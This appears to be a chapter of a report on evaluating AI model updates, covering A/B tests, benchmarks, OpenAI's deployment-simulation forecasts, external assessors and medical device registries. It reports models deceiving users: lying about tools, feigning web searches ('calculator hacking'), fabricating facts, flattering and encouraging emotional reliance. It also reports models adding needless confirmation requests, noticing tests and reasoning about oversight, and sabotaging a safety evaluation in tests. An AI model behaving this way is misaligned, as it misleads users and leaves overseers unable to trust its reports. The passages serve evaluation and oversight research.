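By August 2025, OpenAI was measuring sycophancy in live tests. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports early A/B tests that used a random sample of replies. Sycophancy was 69% less common with the main GPT-5 model than with the latest GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paid users. On a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 to 0.052.

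What the company measures did improve, but the results have two limits. The live figures are relative, so readers can't tell from them how often GPT-5 was still sycophantic. And OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, so the lower offline score could partly reflect training to that measure, much as HH's approval ratings could reflect training on thumbs-up. OpenAI also worked on how its models respond to people in distress. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an October update, made with more than 170 mental health experts, that cut inadequate responses to them by 65% to 80%.

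OpenAI still aimed to increase engagement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the same month the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated was perhaps 100,000 people. Some of them protested that its successor was cold.

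There is less evidence about other companies. Meta's eight tests ended in the month of the GPT-4o update, so they can't show whether Meta learned from that case. Meta required versions to pass safety tests before deployment, but it judged their success by engagement. The Copilot engineers now weigh each result against the whole scorecard and hands-on testing, although their guardrail metrics are still based on logged behaviour.

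### Trials that measured loneliness and attachment

A company can also randomise users and measure how they are doing. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had done this before the GPT-4o update (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They asked 981 people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use.

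At the same level of daily use, people who used the neutral voice ended up 0.04 points less lonely than those who used text, on a scale from 1 to 4. That difference is tiny, and adjusting for daily use makes it less reliable, because people spent longer with the voice versions and the groups being compared are therefore no longer purely random. People who used the chatbot most were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But the trial didn't randomise how long people talked, and the MIT Media Lab describes these correlations as not causal.

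Every group used a chatbot, so the trial couldn't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) made that comparison by randomly assigning people to use a companion chatbot or play word games for at least ten minutes a day. After three weeks, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health.

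*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, run by the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, that is closer to a comparison between versions. The researchers made five variants of one model by adjusting its internal activations. The variants ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one variant, and the participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

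In the first session, people rated the warm variants 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. People with the warm variants reported an average of 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and their intentions to seek AI companionship rose. They didn't find the warm variants more helpful, and four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health.

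If the gap closed at a steady rate, the warm variants would have led by about 10 points on average in the first week. A seven-day test of how engaging people found each variant would therefore have shown nearly the full initial advantage. A longer test that counted return visits might not be more informative, because people who come back out of attachment look the same in the logs as people who come back because the chatbot helps them.

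### Effects that reverse after the test

Most A/B tests last two weeks or less, which is often long enough for business decisions. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months 95% of the time. The experts at their workshop agreed that effects rarely change sign, but noted that systematic public evidence is scarce.

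They also agreed that reversals are more common in some cases, such as when the quality of content changes. A worse product can look more engaging at first. Facebook switched off some of its quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. Microsoft deliberately gave some users of its search engine, Bing, worse results. These users put more effort into rewording their searches, then gradually came back less often.

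Flattery is probably like clickbait, in that people like it at the time and may regret it later. If so, the 95% agreement at Netflix is little reassurance about updates to a chatbot's personality. Two months is also much shorter than the two-year Facebook test.

### Effects on other people, consent and secrecy

An ordinary A/B test assumes that the version one user gets doesn't affect anyone else. Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025) explain in *Challenges in Statistics* why this assumption often fails online. If Airbnb adds videos to half of its listings, customers may switch to those listings from the other half, and the test shows a gain even if total bookings stay the same. With chatbots, a teacher who has the new version may share its lesson plans with colleagues on the old one, which makes the difference between the versions look too small. Some of the people affected aren't users.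 For example, no log records what happens to a man's partner after a chatbot persuades him not to apologise to her.

People in an ordinary A/B test usually don't know they are in one. For its trial with MIT, OpenAI obtained approval from an ethics board, registered its questions in advance, got explicit informed consent and paid each participant $100, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). OpenAI mentions none of these steps in its account of the April A/B test. Companies shouldn't have to ask for consent every time they change a button's colour, but the case for asking is stronger when they change the personality of a chatbot that people consult about suicide.

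Companies don't have to publish their results either. Meta published its engagement figures almost a year after the last test. OpenAI has described the April result without giving the number of users, the length of the test or the size of any effect. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a test was well run or how many unfavourable results stayed private.

Continuous A/B testing is the fastest and most convincing way to find out whether the current version of a model is worse than the last on something the company logs. It can't show an effect on anything that nobody measured, and the harms that worry hospitals and schools rarely appear in the logs. Some of those harms are also too rare for even a large test to detect.

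### What a hospital could do with its own A/B tests

A hospital has far fewer users than Meta, but it can choose its own measures and access patients' records. Suppose it uses an AI tool that drafts discharge letters, and the supplier releases a new version. If the supplier keeps both versions available, the hospital could randomly assign half its doctors to the new one for a month. The primary metric might be the time doctors spend correcting drafts.

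Relying on this metric alone would repeat OpenAI's mistake. A more fluent draft may take less time to correct because doctors trust it more and miss its errors. The hospital needs a guardrail that doesn't depend on the doctors' approval. Reviewers who don't know which version drafted each letter could check a random sample of the final letters for clinically important errors.

Suppose 4% of letters contain such an error now, and the hospital wants to rule out a rise to 6%. It accepts a 5% risk of passing a version that is that much worse, and wants an 80% chance of passing one that is no worse. It needs about

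n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,190 letters per version.

Letters by the same doctor tend to resemble each other, so the comparison needs more of them. With 20 letters per doctor and an intraclass correlation (ρ) of 0.02, the formula for cluster trials gives about 1,640 letters from 82 doctors per version. At five minutes a letter, reviewing both versions would take around 270 hours. A large hospital could manage that for a major update, and smaller ones could share the work.

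The hospital should write down its metrics, its margin and how many times it will analyze the results before it starts. If it plans five analyses of the primary metric, it can use Pocock's 1.58% significance level at each. It should investigate any dangerous error immediately, without waiting for statistical significance. The hospital's ethics committee should decide beforehand what to tell doctors and patients. A few randomly chosen doctors could then stay on the old version for as long as the supplier allows, so that the hospital can compare outcomes that take longer to appear, such as readmissions.

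The hospital can first ask for the supplier's own A/B results, including the number of users, the length of the test and every guardrail metric. If the supplier can report only that users preferred the new version, it has the same kind of evidence OpenAI had when it launched HH.

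## Testing each version before release

An A/B test exposes real users to a new version, so developers test it beforehand, when a bad answer can't reach anyone. Deployers can do the same before they accept an update. The usual method is re-benchmarking, or running the same fixed tests on each new version. In 2026 OpenAI described a second method, which replays real conversations through an unreleased model to forecast how often it will misbehave.

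### Fixed tests and pass marks

A benchmark has a fixed set of prompts, a way of grading the answers, and usually a pass mark. The pass mark can be absolute, such as unsafe answers to at most 5% of the prompts, or it can depend on the last version's score. Using both is safer because small declines between versions can add up.

Because both versions answer the same prompts, evaluators can compare them item by item. Suppose the old version fails 50 of 1,000 prompts and the new one fails 60. They fail 25 of the same prompts, so the old version alone fails another 25 and the new version alone fails 35. The prompts on which they agree reveal nothing about the difference, so the test uses only the rest:

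z = (35 − 25) ÷ √(35 + 25) ≈ 1.3

This is below 1.96, the usual threshold, so the extra failures could be due to chance. Someone should still read the 35 new failures, because one of them might be a dangerous dose.

A team can run such a comparison for every update, and the FDA has proposed elements that benchmarks should include. But a good score can mislead in several ways. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, shows some of them with one of the company's tests, Challenging Prompts. The test consists of prompts from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved.

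One problem is saturation, when every version gets nearly the same top score. All four GPT-5-series models in the study gave unsafe answers to 0.0% of the prompts about extremism. But the rate of extremist content in ChatGPT was 0.1 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5, 2.0 with GPT-5.1, 0.8 with GPT-5.2 and 4.6 with GPT-5.4.

OpenAI also chose the prompts for their difficulty, so they are unrepresentative. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, unsafe answers to the test prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate of such answers in ChatGPT fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. A fixed test covers only what its designers thought to include, which is how the sycophantic GPT-4o update passed OpenAI's checks.

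If a benchmark is public, copies may end up in the training data, and a high score may then reflect memorization. Developers may also train towards a test without copying it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model does what its developers intend. A deployer can keep its test prompts private, and can write new ones for each update if it can still run the old version on them.

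A model may also detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It may then behave better than it would with real users, which would make the score too optimistic.

### Deployment simulation step by step

Replaying real conversations avoids several of these problems. OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Sample recent conversations with the current model. For each, pick a user's message at random, keep everything up to that message, and delete the rest. Researchers call the part they keep the prefix.
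2. Have the candidate model, the one awaiting release, write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze the instructions for the AI graders that detect each kind, and count. If the graders flag 25 of 100,000 replies as hateful, the forecast is 25 per 100,000.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates with the forecasts.

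Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories. Eleven covered harmful content, such as hate or advice on self-harm, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's output. GPT-5 was the starting point, so the forecasts are for the three later models.

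Step 5 lets OpenAI find out how wrong its forecasts were, which is unusual among safety tests. But OpenAI uses the same graders before and after release. If they miss a subtle kind of deception, they miss it both times, so the forecast still looks accurate.

### How good the forecasts were

Before a release, a developer mainly wants to know which kinds of misbehaviour will become more common. Williams and colleagues could compare replay with a fixed test, Challenging Prompts, for nine content categories. Over the three releases, the rate of misbehaviour in ChatGPT changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

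Half of the fixed test's six misses were on extremism, where its score never changed. Without that category, replay leads by only two cases, with 9 of 10 right to the fixed test's 7. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, replay was right 8 times and the fixed test 9 times, so both did about as well as a coin flip. Some of the large changes also rest on very few replies. For GPT-5.1, a rate of 2.0 per 100,000 in about 200,000 conversations is about four replies.

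The figure of 12 of 13 also depends on knowing afterwards which rates changed a lot. Before release, a developer has only the forecasts, and some of the large changes they predicted never happened. For GPT-5.2, the replay forecast was that unsafe answers about self-harm would fall from 7.3 to 1.3 per 100,000, but the actual rate in ChatGPT fell only from 5.5 to 5.0.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, calculated by dividing the larger of the forecast and observed rates by the smaller. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. That is accurate enough to tell a rare problem from a common one, but too rough to detect a 20% rise.

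### Assuming that nothing will change

A developer could also forecast that every rate will stay the same as the last model's, which requires no further testing. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that replay would beat this forecast for GPT-5.4, but the results didn't support it. Replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

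They scored each forecast by

loss = −[k × ln(p) + (1 − k) × ln(1 − p)]

where p is the forecast rate and k the observed one. The loss is smallest when p equals k, and it grows quickly if the forecast calls something very rare and it then happens often. Six of the 20 categories show how mixed the results were:

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
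|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay's forecasts were very good for lying about tools, which became three times as common, and about equally bad for fabricated facts, so the two nearly cancel out in the average. Most of the remaining deficit comes from calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. Replay forecast that this would become much rarer, but it more than tripled, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

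Calculator hacking is also the method's best success at finding new problems. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that the automated search in step 3 would have detected it before release. That finding is retrospective, and it rests on one case because the researchers knew of no other significant new misalignment in the ChatGPT conversations.

The researchers traced the largest errors by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Because the users and the model were the same as in ChatGPT, any systematic difference had to come from the replay software. With perfect software, the largest error would have been about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was a sampling pipeline that differed from ChatGPT's, and they say they have since fixed it. If so, later forecasts should be much better, but that still has to be tested on a new release.

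### Conversations that replay leaves out

The 1.3 million conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study left out business accounts (ChatGPT Enterprise), the API, the coding agent Codex, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file, so a hospital that uses a model through the API, or uploads patients' letters to it, can't assume that the forecasts apply to its staff's conversations.

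Replay also generates only one reply per conversation, and the earlier replies come from the old model, so the test can't show what happens when the new model flatters someone for an hour. That might be why replay missed the rise in emotional reliance, although the study didn't test this explanation. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns.

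Users change as well. In many categories, rates varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although OpenAI was also editing system prompts during that time. The researchers now think recent conversations make better prefixes than a sample from several months. OpenAI adds that the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

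An unreleased agent that could edit live files during a test might do the damage that the test is meant to prevent. The researchers therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They then showed a third model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had it pick the real one. At first it chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the second model had the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

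### What "outcome-blinded" guarantees

Williams and colleagues call their GPT-5.4 forecasts "outcome-blinded", a weaker safeguard than the term may suggest. They registered the first forecasts on March 6, 2026. The paper says this was before GPT-5.4's release, but OpenAI's changelog dates the release to March 5, so the forecasts could have preceded it by only hours. The researchers then made the replay software more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before they first looked at the outcomes.

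Blinding kept the team from adjusting its forecasts to fit the results, a form of p-hacking. But the final forecasts came more than six weeks after GPT-5.4's release, so they couldn't have informed the decision to launch it. By then OpenAI staff and the public had plenty of experience with the model, some of which could have influenced what the team chose to improve. Outsiders also have to take the team's word that nobody looked at the results early.

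After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in their inputs. They had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, and they had miscalculated the forecasts from Challenging Prompts. Both corrections made replay look worse:

| Stage | Replay against no change | Replay against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, March 6 | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
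| Updated forecasts, April 20 | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| After corrections | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The last p-value is below the usual 5% threshold, but the researchers warn against treating it as confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. They deserve credit for publishing all three stages, since a reader who saw only the middle row would think much better of the method.

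### Whether the model can tell

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a fresh copy of the model whether each conversation was real or a test. They also had monitors check the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for statements that it was in an alignment test and for "metagaming", or any reasoning about oversight.

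| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test | States that it is being tested | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

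The first column shows that the model can recognise a test when asked. It mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions, so this doesn't show that it thinks about being tested while it works. The other two columns are more worrying. The monitors rated how much metagaming influenced the model's decisions on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 50.5 in the scheming tests and 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests, but 0.08 in real use.

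The 26.8% comes almost entirely from one large set of tests, in which the model has a chance to sabotage a safety evaluation. In 43.7% of those cases, the model mentioned being tested. It never mentioned this in eight of the other 14 scheming tests. An evaluator should therefore measure a model's awareness of being tested separately for each test.

Replay resembles real use on all three measures, as expected with real prompts. Statements by the model that it was being tested were less frequent in replay than in real use. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one commenter attributed this to tools that fail or files that change unexpectedly, which can prompt such statements even when a real user is waiting.

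### A weaker version for outsiders

Only OpenAI can replay recent ChatGPT conversations, but anyone can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their conversations published. To test a model, an outsider can sample these conversations, remove the last reply from each, have the model write a new one, and have another model grade it.

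OpenAI's researchers tried this with 100,000 WildChat conversations per model. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when the researchers used recent ChatGPT conversations. The forecasts were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought, and hiding it from the grader raised the average error on misalignment from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

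The old conversations suit ordinary chat better than tool use. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found errors about 37 times as large in the six categories most relevant to agents. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an alignment test developed by Anthropic, the two rankings almost agreed (a rank correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both tests may mostly reflect general quality, such as how well a model handles uncertainty, rather than rare and serious failures. GPT-5.4 may also favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3, an older OpenAI model, hardly changed the ranking,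 but o3 could share the bias.

A deployer may do better with its own conversations, if its privacy rules and contracts allow it. A clinic could replay last month's messages through a new version before accepting the update. How many it needs depends on how rare a problem it wants to find. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a problem that occurs at rate r, it needs about

n = 3 ÷ r

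replies, so 3,000 for a problem that occurs once in 1,000. Few clinics could do much better than that, and one case is enough to raise an alarm but not to compare two versions.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

Almost all of these results come from OpenAI's study of its own models. In autumn 2026, the large developers began to let outsiders check such work from inside the companies. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the nonprofit that ran the coding trials. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Anthropic can't veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require some redactions.

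Those redactions can be extensive. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that evidence was missing, but readers can't check most of the reasoning behind those conclusions.

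In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, on November 16, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the announcement. Two of the assessors have published their terms.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
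| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests measure deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December; no payment; can't publish results on internal-only models |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that its tests may have missed | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

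OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this kind of permission a "meta-transparency" right. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a further safeguard: an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full, unredacted findings.

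In September, Sam Altman promised assessors "employee-like access". Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Access to employees matters because they can point assessors to problems the assessors wouldn't think to look for. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

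### Whether the checks can keep pace

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on November 17, the day after it announced the assessors, so the new assessments couldn't have informed that release. Its last three main releases came 8 and 11 weeks apart. Apollo's pilot alone lasts about 17 weeks, so at that pace OpenAI will release at least one more model before the pilot ends.

Reviews of Anthropic's models have also lagged behind the models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models of July 15 and appeared 16 weeks later, on November 5. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from those models were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A warning that arrives 16 weeks late can still change how a company treats its next model, but it comes too late to affect what the company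 has already done with the last one.

Assessors can work faster with less access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the August report and written under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Even this lightweight review did not come out until October 20. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a security flaw, but it delays publication further.

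But outside assessors don't have to examine every version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed companies as a whole and was designed to be repeated periodically, independent of releases. Looking beyond the final model also matters because, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Monitoring systems and test suites probably change more slowly than models. If assessors establish once or twice a year that a developer's tests detect what they should, the developer can run those tests on every version in between.

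Assessors could also make the forecasts from deployment simulation more trustworthy. OpenAI would give them its frozen forecasts before a release, and they would extract the outcomes three weeks later and publish the comparison. Readers wouldn't have to rely on the company's account of when it made a forecast or who had seen the results.

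## Registries of trials, products and outcomes

Forecasts and test results are easier to trust when somebody other than the developer keeps a dated copy. Registries do this, and there are three kinds. A trial registry shows what researchers planned and what they changed later. A product registry shows which products a regulator has authorised or a company has declared. An outcome registry shows what happened to the people who received each product. A hospital can use a product registry to check whether its AI tool has been authorised or declared, but not to find out how patients have fared since.

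### Recording a model swap in a trial registry

ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's trial registry, archives every version of a trial's record, so anyone can compare the original plan with the final one. In *Detection and Monitoring of Outcome Reporting Changes Using a Large Language Model*, Bulovic, Wunnava and colleagues made this comparison for 27,227 drug trials. In 40.7%, the trial's researchers had added, removed or substantially modified a primary outcome after the trial began. The share was 47.7% for industry-funded trials and 32.9% for the others. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o made the comparisons. On 100 records that people had also labelled, it scored 0.88 out of 1 for spotting added outcomes but only 0.67 for modified ones, the most common kind of change.

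The registry didn't prevent any of these changes, and some of them probably had good reasons. But it let outsiders find them years later.

Researchers could record a change of model in the same way. Suppose the blood-pressure trial had switched from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 when OpenAI withdrew GPT-5 from ChatGPT. The trialists would edit the description of the intervention to name both models and give the date of the switch, the reason for it, and the number of patients already enrolled (1,350 per arm). They would need to include the date of the switch because the archive records only the date of the edit.

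A trial registry is limited to what researchers enter. If they access a model through an alias and the developer points it to a new snapshot, they may not notice the change and so fail to report it. Requiring them to enter the model version, with start and end dates, would at least make them check.

### Product registries list names

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices included 1,430 devices authorised by the end of 2025, according to *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*. For each device, the study extracted the decision date, submission number, device name, company, specialist panel and product code, none of which identifies the version in use. The study counted authorisations, so an update that needs no new authorisation would not change the count.

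It isn't always clear which devices belong on a list of AI-enabled medical devices. The FDA mostly searches companies' public summaries for AI-related terms. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* explains that Australia's regulator searches product names and intended purposes, and adds devices that companies declare. The FDA has said it will explore ways to tag devices that contain foundation models, which would help hospitals see which products depend on another company's updates. When MedTech Dive downloaded the FDA's list on May 11, 2026, the agency had last updated it on March 4.

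Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, reviewed 20 regulators' databases and found that most had no tag for AI and that their links to device versions varied. Approvals, recalls and reports of harm usually sit in separate databases. Even when they had traced a product's history, the researchers found it hard to judge how far clinical data on an earlier version applied to the version on sale. They suggest linking successive versions through unique device identifiers, which several regulators already require.

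The EU's device database, EUDAMED, is only partly in force. Companies have had to use its device registration module since May 28, 2026, and the deadline for older devices was November 28, according to HPRA, the Irish regulator. The modules for reports of harm and for clinical investigations aren't yet mandatory, as Obelis' *EUDAMED becomes mandatory on 28 May 2026* notes. Hospitals can therefore use the mandatory parts to confirm that a device exists, but not to find out whether it has hurt anyone.

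The EU's AI Act requires a database of "high-risk" systems, such as those that schools or employers use to make important decisions about people. *Annex VIII* lists what providers must submit, including a trade name, "any additional unambiguous reference" that makes the system traceable, the system's purpose, and whether it is still on the market. A provider could put a version number in the reference, but the annex has no specific field for one, nor any fields for counts of use or outcomes. Providers must keep their entries up to date, but the annex doesn't require them to keep earlier versions, so an update could erase the history that ClinicalTrials.gov would preserve. Under *Article 49*, some entries go into a section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read.

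Henning (2026), in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, reported that the European Commission wouldn't set up the EU database of high-risk AI systems until the second half of 2027. The EU has also postponed its main rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2, 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). But Henning notes that the amendments didn't postpone the article requiring registration. Companies may therefore have had to register since August 2, 2026, in a database that the Commission hadn't built.

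Health services and industry groups have started their own registries. England's opened in January 2026 for AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. It began with 19 suppliers, according to NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026), and had 30 by October 8. The public page, NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry*, lists companies and a few product names but no models or versions, so it would not show that a supplier had replaced the language model behind its scribe. NHS organisations can read the suppliers' evidence on a procurement site, but have to make their own decisions about safety. In the United States, the Coalition for Health AI runs a registry where developers can upload descriptions of their tools for free, according to Healthcare Dive. Both registries help buyers draw up a shortlist.

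### How registries exposed a failing hip

Orthopaedic surgeons have kept outcome registries for decades, and one case shows what these can do. The ASR was a metal-on-metal hip made by DePuy, a division of Johnson & Johnson. It came as a resurfacing implant, which caps the top of the thighbone, and as a conventional one, which replaces it. Graves (2011), in *What is happening with hip replacement?*, tells the story from the Australian side:

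| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003–2004 | Both implants enter the Australian market |
| 2006 | The national registry first publishes concerns about the resurfacing implant |
| 2007 | The registry names it an outlier, with over twice the repeat-surgery rate of all other resurfacing implants combined |
| 2008 and 2009 | The registry names both implants as outliers |
| December 2009 | DePuy withdraws both in Australia, where more than 5,500 patients have one |
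| August 2010 | DePuy recalls both worldwide, after about 93,000 patients have received one |

Within six years, 13.6% of the conventional ASR hip implants and 11.1% of the ASR resurfacing implants had needed repeat surgery. After the first year and a half, patients with the conventional ASR needed repeat surgery at almost five times the rate of the comparison group. By contrast, 95% of Australians who have a hip replacement still have a working joint ten years later.

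The method depends on complete records. *Data Resource Profile* (Zhou, Wall and colleagues, 2025) describes how staff at every hospital fill in a form at each operation with details of the patient, surgery and implant. The registry checks these forms against health department records and captures 99% of the country's joint replacements. It includes patients unless they opt out. Its main endpoint is revision, an operation that removes, replaces or adds any part of the implant. A revision is hard to overlook, and whichever hospital performs it sends in a form. The registry also matches its records with the national death index to identify patients who have died.

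The registry records how many people have each implant and for how long, so it can calculate revision rates. According to *Safety notices and registry outlier data measure different aspects of safety*, it flags an implant if revisions per 100 implant-years are more than twice the group's rate and chance would produce that many revisions less than 5% of the time. Suppose the group's rate is 1 per 100 implant-years, and 300 patients have each had a new implant for two years. At the group's rate, they would have 6 revisions in those 600 implant-years. If they have 13, the rate is 2.2 and chance would produce 13 or more only about 0.9% of the time, so the registry flags the implant. With 30 patients and 2 revisions, the rate would be higher (3.3), but chance would produce 2 or more 12% of the time, so the registry would not flag it.

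After an implant is automatically flagged, statisticians adjust for differences between patients. If the excess of poor outcomes remains, a panel of independent surgeons decides whether to name the implant in the annual report. These steps keep an implant from being named just because surgeons used it in harder cases.

A registry can reveal that a product is failing without being able to stop its use. The British registry's 2009 report ranked DePuy's ASR last among hip resurfacing implants, with 7.5% failing within three years, but the company left it on the market until August 2010 (*Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants*). An AI registry would therefore need a rule for who must act when it shows a problem, and how soon.

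### What an AI registry would have to record

The nearest existing equivalent is Assess-AI, a registry the American College of Radiology runs for hospitals that use AI to read scans. *Assess-AI Ingest Specification* (Bialecki, 2024) lists the data that must accompany every AI result, including the manufacturer, model, software version, host platform and the date the AI ran. The registry covers 12 uses, such as detecting bleeding in the brain (American College of Radiology, 2026).

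Assess-AI solves the version problem for imaging software, but it measures whether the AI agrees with the radiologist's report, not outcomes. A language model extracts a finding from the report, which the American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs* call "surrogate ground truth". If radiologists see the AI's answer first and defer to it, agreement will rise even when both are wrong. An update to the language model could also change the score. Participation is voluntary and costs a practice between $1,500 and $12,500, depending on its size. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that only four health systems were fully live, with dozens more preparing to join.

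A registry for AI assistants that could do what the hip registry did would need five things:

- a version identifier that works like the batch number on a medicine
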